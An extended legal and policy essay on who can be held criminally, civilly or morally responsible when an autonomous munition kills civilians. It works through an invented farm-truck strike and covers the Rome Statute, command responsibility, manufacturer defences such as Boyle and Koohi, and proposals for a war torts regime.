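Suppose one of the valley munitions kills a family in a farm truck, and investigators recover everything they want, from the software and settings to the test reports and launch order. A prosecutor still has to prove that somebody committed a crime. That takes a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and the mental state that the particular crime requires (*mens rea*). When Marta Bo, who studies international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, published *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* in 2025, she knew of no prosecution over an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting. None appears to have begun since. Lawyers therefore have to reason from the treaties and from cases about ordinary weapons.

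### What the treaties make criminal

Not every breach of IHL is a war crime. A commander who fails to take feasible precautions has broken the law, but neither of the two main treaties makes that failure a crime in itself.

The more detailed treaty is the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC). In the consolidated text from the International Criminal Court (2021), Article 8 includes three crimes that could fit the farm truck:

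- "intentionally directing attacks against" civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting
- intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, such as the truck itself
- intentionally launching an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage

Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with both intent and knowledge, unless the crime specifies its own state of mind. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

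Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so automation bias is a fairly good defence at the ICC. An officer who honestly believed the software when it labelled a drilling truck a launcher did not intentionally attack a civilian object, even if a minute's checking would have exposed the error.

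Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the attacker does it "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. For indiscriminate attacks, the article also requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. In the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

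### Where courts draw the line

A commander who wants civilians to die acts with *intent*. One who doesn't want them to die but knows that they will acts with *knowledge*. A *reckless* commander is aware that civilians may well die and takes that risk without justification. A *negligent* commander fails to notice a danger that a careful one would have noticed.

Courts agree that intent can support a conviction but disagree about whether recklessness can. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the ICRC's reading of "wilfully" in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. *War torts* (Crootof, 2016) describes a similar standard in international law and most national systems, where the prosecutor must show intent or recklessness, depending on the violation.

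The ICC is stricter. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, it declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it, as Zamani notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*. Its judges have read "will occur" as requiring near certainty.

The requirement of knowledge is awkward to apply to a machine with a known error rate. In an invented example, one strike in ten hits a civilian vehicle, the errors are independent, and every munition strikes something. A commander who launches four munitions has a 34% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle, and one who launches forty has a chance of more than 98%. The second commander can be practically certain of killing civilians, though the weapon is equally accurate in both cases. It is unclear whether a court would treat near-certainty that some strike will kill civilians as knowledge. If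 it did, the commanders who launch the most munitions would be the easiest to convict, which seems about right.

Many cases would never reach the ICC. Unless the Security Council refers a situation to it, the court needs the consent of the state where the crime happened or of the accused person's own state. Ukraine joined in 2025, so the court could examine the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so as things stand the court could not examine the strike on the school in Minab. Article 8 also gives priority to crimes that are part of a plan or happen on a large scale, so a strike on a single farm truck would probably be a matter for a national court.

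### One strike, four commanders

The versions of the example differ only in the commander's state of mind. In each, the commander launches four munitions into the valley, and one kills the family.

One commander wants to drive the farmers out and chooses a target profile that matches their trucks. Any competent court could convict the commander, because the munition is the murder weapon. It could also convict an operator who understood the profile and an engineer who wrote it for that purpose. Following orders would not excuse the operator. Article 33 allows that defence only if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not "manifestly unlawful".

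Another commander wants to hit only launchers, but knows from earlier operations that about half of the munitions' strikes on busy roads like this one hit civilian vehicles. If all four munitions strike, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 94%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. But in 2008 the ICC's pre-trial judges held in Katanga that attacking civilians requires direct intent, as Bo notes, and this commander was aiming at launchers. International judges have sometimes inferred an intention to attack civilians from how indiscriminate an attack was. The prosecutor could instead charge a disproportionate attack, but would have to prove that the expected civilian deaths were clearly excessive compared with the benefit of stopping rocket fire on a base. A conviction is therefore possible at the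 ICC and more likely in a court that accepts recklessness.

The next commander has a report warning that the software confuses farm trucks with launchers in dry weather. A commander who read it and launched anyway, hoping the software would be right this time, was probably reckless. The ICC would probably acquit, while a court that followed the Galić judgment could convict. If the commander never opened the report, that was negligence, which is not a war crime under either standard. Commanders therefore have an incentive to leave such reports unread, because reading them increases their legal risk. Many national courts reduce this problem by treating people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but a prosecutor has to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

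The last commander had no warning that the munitions would misidentify this truck. The tests were realistic, and the munitions had worked well for months. No court should convict the commander or the operator, who had no warning either. Somebody further back, such as a tester, might still be guilty if they knew about the fault and kept quiet.

| Commander's state of mind | ICC | Court that accepts recklessness | Domestic or military offence |
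|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty | Murder |
| Knew the munitions often hit civilians there | Possibly guilty | Probably guilty | Probably some form of unlawful killing |
| Read the report and took the risk | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Possibly manslaughter |
| Never opened the report | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly negligent homicide or dereliction of duty |
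| Had no warning | Not guilty | Not guilty | None |

### The operator who only watches

The crew member who launches the munitions faces the same tests as the commander and usually knows less about the weapon. The harder case is an operator who sees refugees turn onto the road and doesn't press a working recall button.

Bo expects war crimes cases to shift towards such failures to act, because people are increasingly left only to supervise. National criminal law often punishes someone who had a duty to act and did not. The Rome Statute has no such general rule, only a special one for commanders and other superiors. A prosecutor at the ICC would have to argue that launching the munitions and letting them continue was a single intentional attack. The operator would also need a real chance to stop it, so someone who had three seconds and a blurred picture may have done nothing wrong.

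### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Zamani traces the modern doctrine to 1945, when an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to. They are liable if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly and they failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation. Additional Protocol I has a narrower test of knowledge, quoted in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)* (Scherer, 2016). Superiors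 must have known or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to.

Lawyers are drawn to this doctrine because its "should have known" standard lets the ICC convict a military commander for something like negligence, which Article 30 otherwise rules out. If that standard applied to munitions, a commander who never opened the test report could be convicted.

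Command responsibility applies as usual when a human subordinate misuses an autonomous weapon. If a lieutenant uses the weapon to attack farmers and a colonel finds out and does nothing, the colonel is liable, just as if the lieutenant had used a rifle.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) gives four reasons why command responsibility fails when the weapon makes the error and no human subordinate is at fault. A machine has no mens rea, so it commits no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander may not know enough to expect the unlawful strike. Nobody can punish a machine, and a commander may be unable to stop one that acts faster than people can. If communications fail, the commander may have no effective control over it.

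The absence of a crime seems decisive, at least at the ICC. Under Article 22, its judges must interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, not extend them by analogy, and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Calling a loitering munition "forces" that commit "crimes" would break all three rules.

The other objections are weaker. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others with the same programming. It probably should, because identical copies of software share the same faults. This makes one robot's unlawful act better evidence about the others than one soldier's crime is about other soldiers. A commander can also prevent a munition's errors by not launching it, even if it cannot be recalled in flight.

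### Proposals for repair

Writers have proposed several ways round the missing crime.

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako proposes applying command responsibility directly to autonomous weapons. Commanders would be liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon under their control was likely to commit violations and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them. Mako thinks that fielding a weapon with serious and foreseeable targeting defects could already lead to liability for war crimes. But he also concedes that command responsibility was designed for human hierarchies and fails when applied to autonomous weapons. His proposal is a sensible account of what the law should punish, but it goes beyond what Article 28 now covers.

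According to Zamani, Paola Gaeta would adapt the rule on people who commit crimes through others. She would treat the weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" and hold its user liable if the user exercised enough control and foresaw the likely outcome. But Article 25 covers crimes committed "through another person", and a munition is not a person. It is also not obvious why a court would need this rule when it could just call the system a weapon. In work that Bo cites, Gaeta answers that if an autonomous system fails and makes a prohibited attack, it is unclear whether the attack counts as the user's act.

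In Zamani's summary, Gabriel Hallevy goes furthest, attributing an "algorithmic mens rea" to some systems and making them criminally liable much as companies are. In theory this could supply the missing crime needed to hold a commander responsible, though convicting the weapon first would be an odd way to do that. But the ICC can try only human beings, and Human Rights Watch objects that a machine cannot be deterred by punishment or experience it.

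Two practical measures look more useful. Jonathan Kwik recommends thorough technical training for commanders. This would help with Zamani's worry that "should have known" loses its meaning when commanders do not understand their weapons, because training raises what a court can reasonably expect them to know. Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders record their legal and operational intentions before deployment. Zamani points out that software may misinterpret such instructions on the battlefield, but the record would still be good evidence of what the commander intended.

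### Charging the people who built it

An engineer may know far more about a weapon's faults than any commander. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen and an adviser to the ICC's prosecutor, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen (Heller, 2023). The officer who activated it knew nothing of the fault, but the programmer who tested its object recognition did. Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, and that there is therefore no accountability gap.

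The example is open to challenge. Aiding and abetting normally requires a crime to assist, and the officer has not committed one. At the ICC the helper must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, but a programmer who hid the fault to save a contract had a different purpose. Article 25 also allows the prosecutor to argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but the prosecutor would then have to prove that the programmer intended an attack on civilians. Heller's argument is stronger under the case law of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which generally required helpers only to know that they were assisting a crime.

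Timing is another obstacle. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the ICC's rules require the accused to have been aware of the facts that made it a conflict. The engineer may have written the valley software three years before the war. A prosecutor could reply that the strike is the crime and that people can help with a crime in advance, for example by supplying a gun for a robbery. But the gun's supplier knows about the robbery, while the engineer would have had to foresee crimes in a war that had not started.

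The nearest precedents involve wartime suppliers. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz during the war, but the prosecution argued that he knew the SS was using it to kill people.

Engineers who update weapons during a war cannot raise the objection about timing. The team that retrains the valley software overnight knows there is a war, roughly where the munitions will fly, and what went wrong last time. If tests show that the new version attacks ambulances and the team releases it without a warning, the team is much closer to criminal liability than the original designers were.

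Even then, the prosecutor has to show that the engineers' choice caused the deaths. Bo warns that this may be impossible with some AI methods, because nobody can reconstruct why the software classified the target as it did. Testing the saved software on similar images would help, but it might show only that the fault made the strike more likely.

Officials who seriously neglect the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might also be criminally responsible, if that duty binds individuals as well as states. Gaeta raises this possibility, and Bo cites it. But it is doubtful that the duty binds individuals, because the article is addressed to states.

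### Discipline and ordinary crimes

National law can punish carelessness that international law does not. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American armed forces' criminal code, punishes dereliction of duty, including through carelessness. A service member who kills someone through culpable negligence may be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, and a simple lack of due care can be enough for negligent homicide. Many other countries have comparable offences.

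These offences could cover the commander who left the test report unopened. To prove dereliction, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander had a duty and knew, or should have known, about it. An order to read the latest test results before each launch would create such a duty. Without one, the commander could say that checking the software was somebody else's job. For negligent homicide, the court would ask what a reasonably careful commander would have done, which is difficult to establish for a weapon that few people have used. An army can make both offences easier to prove by writing down what its commanders must read, check and record.

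Military prosecutors have occasionally brought such charges over mistaken attacks. In 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training in Afghanistan, killing four. The US Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty. It later dropped the criminal case and disciplined him with a reprimand and the loss of about $5,700 in pay. The Kunduz case also ended in discipline rather than prosecution.

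Military discipline can punish carelessness quickly and can end a career. But the army that made the mistake decides whether to use it, often in private, and relatives of the dead may never learn the result. A reprimand also falls well short of the public condemnation that Human Rights Watch wants from criminal law.

A conviction may also punish the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that pilots continued to take the blame as automated systems took over more of the flying. A negligence charge against the operator who missed the refugees would be easier to bring than one against the officials who decided that one operator could supervise four munitions, but it might do less to prevent the next accident.

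### Is the gap special to machines?

Human Rights Watch accepts that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Its complaint is about unlawful strikes that nobody intended or foresaw. A court can convict a soldier who commits a war crime even if the commander suspected nothing. But if a fully autonomous weapon does the same thing, there is nobody to convict until a commander has received some warning, and by then the weapon may have killed repeatedly. In 2025 Human Rights Watch added that operators cannot predict or prevent the mistakes of "black box" systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.

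The organisation uses "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon without meaningful human control. This definition makes the argument easier to defend, since people who have no real control over a weapon will rarely be to blame for what it hits. The argument applies less clearly to the valley munitions, whose commander chose the place, the hours and the target profile.

Heller replies that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. An unexpected wind may carry bombs from a military base into a nearby civilian area. A soldier may attack a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is a tank, or a drone operator may mistake funeral mourners for Taliban fighters. A court cannot convict the attacker of a war crime in any of these cases unless the attacker acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

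Critics also argue that so many people help to make and use an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller thinks this could make convictions easier, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who knew about the danger. He adds that orders and programming usually leave traces in the machine, and that operators could hardly claim ignorance if they kept using a weapon after it had behaved unpredictably.

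Heller is right that the criminal law treats an error nobody could have foreseen the same way whether a soldier or a munition made it. His comparison with Human Rights Watch's criminal soldier needs care, because a machine that misidentifies a truck is more like a soldier who makes an honest mistake than one who commits murder.

Both gaps exist, but one may be larger than the other. Heller counts recklessness as enough for a conviction in the main argument, but acknowledges in a footnote that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. This requirement matters particularly for autonomous weapons, because a person who launches one normally accepts a known risk of error.

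Autonomous weapons can also reduce the number of people whose state of mind matters. If a hundred soldiers each kill a civilian by mistake, investigators have a hundred decisions to examine and may find that several soldiers fired without looking. If a hundred munitions make the same error after one launch order, investigators may have only one commander to question. One conviction could cover all hundred deaths if that commander was reckless, but otherwise there may be no conviction for any of them.

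Bo agrees that a gap already exists in human warfare, but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen, all of which can change. She also rejects comparing human errors with machine errors, since both arise within one system and are hard to separate. A court that looks for one guilty person may convict an operator who had little control, or find nobody to convict.

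She proposes rethinking the elements of war crimes so that courts pay more attention to failures of supervision and to foreseeable risks, but she does not draft an offence. Drafting one would be difficult because criminal courts convict individuals, and if ten people each made a small error, perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to deserve prison. Spreading responsibility across the whole system could make this problem worse.

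A narrow new offence would avoid some of that difficulty. Lawmakers could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon while consciously disregarding a serious risk that it will attack civilians, or to conceal such a risk from the people who will use it. The offence would cover a commander who launched the weapon after reading a test report that showed the risk, and a tester who suppressed such a report, but not a commander who had no warning.

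In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answered Bo mainly on accuracy. He agreed that lawyers should study how humans and machines work together, but argued that automation bias is a problem only when the machine's advice is wrong. He did not address her points about criminal law, and Bo has the better argument on those. Careless killings by soldiers go unpunished, but that is a reason to change the law for soldiers too, not to accept the same result for machines.

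There would still be some deaths for which nobody could fairly be convicted. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly risked, and argues that no individual can or should be criminally liable for them. She would hold the state responsible instead.

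## Can the state or the manufacturer be made to pay?

Even if no court could fairly convict anyone for killing the family in the farm truck, their relatives may want compensation from the state whose army launched the munition or the company that built it. A case against the state does not require proof that anyone had a guilty mind, but the relatives can rarely bring it themselves. They can sue the company, though in the United States they would probably lose.

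### How a state becomes responsible

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments regularly rely on them as a statement of customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then repair the damage.

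Attribution is fairly easy when an army launches the weapon. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks attribution becomes difficult when a weapon acts unpredictably without specific human direction. Nayak and colleagues have the better argument, because launching the weapon, like firing a shell, is an act of the army whatever the weapon does next.

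A strike is much harder to attribute to a foreign government if a militia launches the munition with that government's help. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, required the state to have "effective control" over the operation. Paying and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I adds that a party to a conflict that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands", and that it is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. This includes acts against orders, so a state could not avoid responsibility by showing that an operator had ignored a ban on using the munitions near the road. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, denies responsibility for its soldiers' "private" acts unless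 it supervised or trained them badly.

The state must also have broken a rule, but nobody needs to have committed a crime. The commander who never opened the test report is not a war criminal, yet an army that ignores its own test results has probably failed to take feasible precautions. Several people can contribute to one breach. Suppose a tester misfiled the report, a clerk forgot to forward it, and the commander didn't know it existed. Perhaps none of them deserves punishment, but the army had the information and did not use it. The strike on the school in Minab may be such a case, if the reports of an uncorrected database entry are right.

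A state in breach owes "full reparation", which means it must restore what it can, pay for what it cannot restore, and, where money is not enough, acknowledge the breach or apologise. It does not owe punitive damages. The amount can be hard to justify even when the breach is clear. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wrongs committed during a war, more than 16 years after finding Uganda responsible. Abraham notes in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the court did not explain how it calculated the total, which one of its judges described as "snatched from thin air".

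### When nobody broke a rule

If the commander had no warning and the munitions had passed realistic tests, the relatives probably have no claim. A reasonable mistake is not a breach, as *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) explains, so the state has no duty to pay. The same is true if the munition correctly hits a launcher and kills the family beside it, as long as the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

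The Pentagon reads the duty of precaution narrowly. Its law of war manual, which Crootof quotes, states that "mere poor military judgment" leading to civilian deaths is not by itself a violation. On that reading, the United States might not be in breach even if a commander should have asked more questions. The legal review of new weapons does not solve this problem, because it establishes only whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, not whether the weapon meets any fixed standard of safety.

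This gap matters particularly for weapons with a known error rate. An army could test its munitions thoroughly, use them only where the remaining risk is reasonable, and still expect to kill a few families every year without owing anything for their deaths.

### What the relatives can do

A state that must make reparation normally owes it to another state. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized", in contrast to human rights law, where the injured person can claim and receive the money. The relatives' government may not want to pursue the claim, may give it up in a peace treaty, and need not pass on any money it wins. In the Congo case, the ICJ said that individuals should ultimately benefit from reparation but gave them no right to claim it.

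A government willing to sue still needs a court that can hear the case, and the International Court of Justice can judge only states that have consented. As of 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. When Iran sued over Flight 655, the United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled before the court ruled on who was at fault.

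Relatives who sue in their own country face *state immunity*, the rule that one state's courts may not try another state for its sovereign acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that this rule protected Germany from Italian lawsuits over Nazi war crimes, so it would presumably protect a state whose munition hit the wrong truck. Relatives who win anyway still have to collect the damages, and state property abroad has its own immunity. Hathaway, Mills and Poston (2023), in *War Reparations*, identify that immunity as an obstacle to using frozen Russian assets for Ukraine.

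Suing in the attacker's own courts avoids that problem but meets another, because governments also limit lawsuits against themselves. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued in the United States and lost their appeal in the Ninth Circuit case *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The court rejected the argument that judges could not review a military decision. But people can sue the US government only where Congress has consented, and Congress has excluded claims arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". The court held that this exception applied without a declaration of war, and that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

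The court gave three main reasons for the exception. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own forces for harming people on the enemy side while defending themselves.

The first reason fits the valley munitions badly. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold months before a battle is not making a life-or-death decision under fire, and more caution at that stage would be welcome. The exception would probably still apply, because it depends on what kind of act caused the harm, and the strike is plainly combat.

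Individuals usually cannot bring claims themselves, and human rights courts are the main exception. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay victims directly, but only for acts committed while the state was a party to its convention. Russia stopped being a party in September 2022, so the court cannot order it to pay the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia.

Those Ukrainian families can instead file claims with a Register of Damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023 to prepare for a claims commission. Crootof describes a 2022 resolution in which the UN General Assembly recognised Russia's duty to make reparation for its violations in Ukraine. If the commission treats the whole invasion as the wrongful act, the families may not have to prove how the drone chose its target or why it crashed, but somebody would still have to fund the payment.

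### Payments without admission

States often pay relatives *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without accepting any legal duty. The United States offered to compensate the families of Flight 655 within days, years before the settlement. As Crootof recounts, Congress first provided compensation for damage by American forces abroad in 1918, and replaced that law with the broader Foreign Claims Act in 1942. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq. The 1942 act excludes harm from combat, but claims officers often found ways around its exclusions, presumably because they thought paying served American interests.

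When a missile hits a family's truck in a war zone, any payment usually depends on an officer's discretion. This can seem perverse, because a family whose car is hit by a careless army driver in a NATO country has an established procedure for claiming damages under the alliance's 1951 agreement on visiting forces.

*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) calls national payment systems, including the American one, "inconsistent, incomplete, and arbitrary". Voluntary payments can reach relatives quickly, without requiring them to prove how classified software works. But the army decides whom to pay and how much, and paying one family does not entitle the next to payment.

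### Suing the manufacturer

A weapons company has no state immunity of its own, but in the United States it can use two defences that courts have derived from the government's immunity.

The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that he could not escape because the hatch opened outwards and would not move against the water pressure. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains the underlying concern that lawsuits against contractors could undermine the government's own protection for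 its discretionary decisions.

This defence is awkward to apply to software that learns from examples. The Pentagon might specify that the munition recognise 95% of launchers in dry farmland, but no official chooses the visual features that make it mistake a particular truck for a launcher. The relatives could argue that a performance target is not a precise specification. The company would reply that officials saw the test results and accepted the error rate. Its position would be weaker if its engineers had retrained the software overnight without government approval of the new version.

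The defence also has limits that matter for cheap drones. According to the New York Law Journal's *Military Contractors Claim Mantle of Government to Defend Tort Suits* (2015), it does not cover standard products the government buys off the shelf, which might include a commercial minicomputer or a general-purpose AI model. The Congressional Research Service notes that Boyle left lower courts to decide whether the defence covers manufacturing defects, such as a badly fitted sensor in a well-designed munition.

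The second defence extends the combatant activities exception to companies. The relatives in Koohi had also sued the builders of the Vincennes's Aegis system over alleged design defects, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed those claims too. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised military force is directed. This defence is broader than Boyle's because it does not depend on specifications or warnings. A manufacturer that hid a known fault from the Pentagon would lose the Boyle defence but might still avoid liability under Koohi. Other courts have disagreed about how widely the exception protects contractors.

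The relatives would therefore have the best chance if the deaths happened outside combat, for example when a munition hit a farm during an exercise, and the company had concealed a fault, departed from the approved design or supplied a standard component. If the family died in the valley during a war, a court that followed Koohi would probably dismiss the claim. The Pentagon could still seek compensation from the company under its contract, but the relatives would have no right to any money it recovered.

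Even without these defences, the relatives would have to prove negligence or a defect. An article on the website Rethinking SLIC argues that makers cannot foresee everything a self-learning weapon might learn, so blaming them for the result would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. That is too generous to makers of ordinary classifiers, who can measure how often their software misidentifies trucks even though they cannot predict which ones. The more serious difficulty is getting evidence, since the software's design and training data may be classified, as Mako points out.

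### The European exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The maker of the valley munitions therefore does not have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Software that also has a civilian use can still fall under the Act.

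The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and gives injured people no general right to compensation, even from civilian companies. The relatives therefore lose no such right through this exclusion, but the Act's record-keeping requirements would have helped them by producing evidence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more relevant. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It does not expressly exclude weapons, but it is unlikely to help after a strike outside the EU, because European courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage happened. After a strike inside the EU, a court would have to decide how much safety people near a weapon are entitled to expect, a test that is awkward to apply to a product designed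 to kill.

### War torts

A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, has proposed an international equivalent, a "war torts" regime, in which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict. She argues that criminal law is suited to acts a society wants to prohibit, and tort law to activities that are useful but dangerous. Domestic courts developed modern tort law partly to deal with accidents caused by industrial machines, and she sees autonomous weapons as a similar case.

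Crootof has broadened her proposal since 2016, when she defined war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, and proposed starting with autonomous weapons. By 2022, according to the abstract of her article *War Torts*, she wanted states to pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians, whatever the weapon. Under the 2016 definition, the family in the case where the commander had no warning has an uncertain claim, because a reasonable mistake may not be a violation. The 2022 version clearly covers them, and also the family killed beside a real launcher.

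A war tort is a kind of claim, and strict liability is one possible standard for deciding it. Under strict liability, the relatives would need to show only that the army's munition caused the deaths, whereas a negligence standard would require them to show that the army had been careless. Crootof argued in 2016 for strict liability for autonomous weapons, because carelessness by a particular person would be nearly impossible to prove. A state could reduce its liability by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. In later work, Crootof left the choice of standard open.

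Strict liability, unlike a negligence rule, would give an army a reason to consider how often and where it uses a weapon, as well as how carefully. Suppose an army launches 200 munitions a month and, despite every reasonable precaution, one in a hundred kills a family of three. Under a negligence rule it pays nothing. Under strict liability, at $150,000 per death (the sum Iran offered after Flight 752), it pays about $900,000 a month. It could halve that bill by launching half as many munitions, or reduce it by keeping them away from farms.

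However, the money would come from the national treasury, and a commander might never notice unless the army charged it to the unit. According to Abraham, Crootof herself came to doubt that liability would directly make states more careful. She now also emphasises the information that claims would provide, since a central body that received all of them could spot repeated failures that individual units miss or ignore.

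That body could be a court, a claims commission or both. Crootof's example of a mixed system is the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, which offered quick payment as an alternative to suing. Under such a system, a family could take the quick payment or bring a slower case against the state that might establish what went wrong.

Donilon and colleagues propose a scheme that a country could adopt alone. Since the Second World War, the United States has provided workers' compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed in war. The proposal would create a similar programme for any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. Adopting it would avoid years of treaty negotiations, but a government could abolish the programme whenever the costs became inconvenient.

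### Rules that do not depend on intent

In November 2026, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz called for a treaty that would place enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable, regardless of what any individual intended. He is concerned about drones that lose their link through jamming, because after that only decisions made before launch can show human fault.

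The law of state responsibility already covers those earlier decisions without proof of criminal intent. His proposal adds company liability, which he says the UN experts' latest draft omits. He does not specify whether companies would pay only for negligence, which courts would hear the claims, or what would happen to defences like those in Boyle and Koohi. Unless a treaty removed or limited those defences, an American manufacturer might be liable in principle but never have to pay.

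### Objections to making states pay

Cost is the most obvious objection. Donilon and colleagues estimate that the wars that followed September 11 directly killed more than 400,000 civilians. At $150,000 each, compensation would come to more than $60 billion. No single state would owe the whole sum, because other forces killed many of those people, but injuries and destroyed homes would add to the total. The sum is large, but the relatives already bear much of the loss, and a scheme limited to autonomous weapons would cost far less at first.

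States may refuse to accept a duty to pay. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, and few have entered into force. Crootof hopes that states will accept the duty if it carries no accusation of crime, and warns that without it, public anger after a disaster could lead to unfair criminal convictions. She cites the Flight 655 settlement as evidence that states might agree. But the settlement shows only that the United States will sometimes pay when it has a choice, which a binding duty would remove.

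Abraham objects to the principle of paying for lawful harm. He argues that peacetime tort law cannot simply be applied to war, where the law permits some injury to people who have not consented to it. The law would contradict itself if it allowed a state to cause certain civilian deaths and also called them wrongs that require reparation. This is a good reason not to describe every payment as a remedy for wrongdoing, but a weaker reason to refuse payment altogether. Abraham accepts that a no-fault administrative scheme could operate alongside fault-based claims.

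States could also come to treat payment as permission to harm civilians. At the roughly $6,000 per death that the United States paid after the Kunduz strike, killing a family of three would cost $18,000, which may be less than the price of the munition. Criminal law would still apply to anyone who killed civilians deliberately. Higher payments would reduce the risk, but they might give the enemy another reason to place its launchers beside farmhouses. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that liability without fault could disturb the balance of interests in the law of war.

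Finally, money may not be what the relatives want most. Human Rights Watch argues that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps them avoid blaming a whole people. Neither payment nor a trial can do that when nobody is guilty. Relatives could still get an explanation. Without one, payment compensates them but holds nobody accountable. A war torts tribunal could demand an explanation before ordering payment, if states gave it the power to see the software, the test results and the launch order.

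## Can anyone be morally responsible for what the machine does?

If no court convicts anyone or orders compensation over the family in the farm truck, the fault may lie in the law, which governments can change. Some philosophers argue that changing the law would not fully solve the problem, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill wrongfully without anyone deserving blame, and no statute can make undeserved blame fair.

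### Knowledge and control

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between courses of action. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it behaves as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

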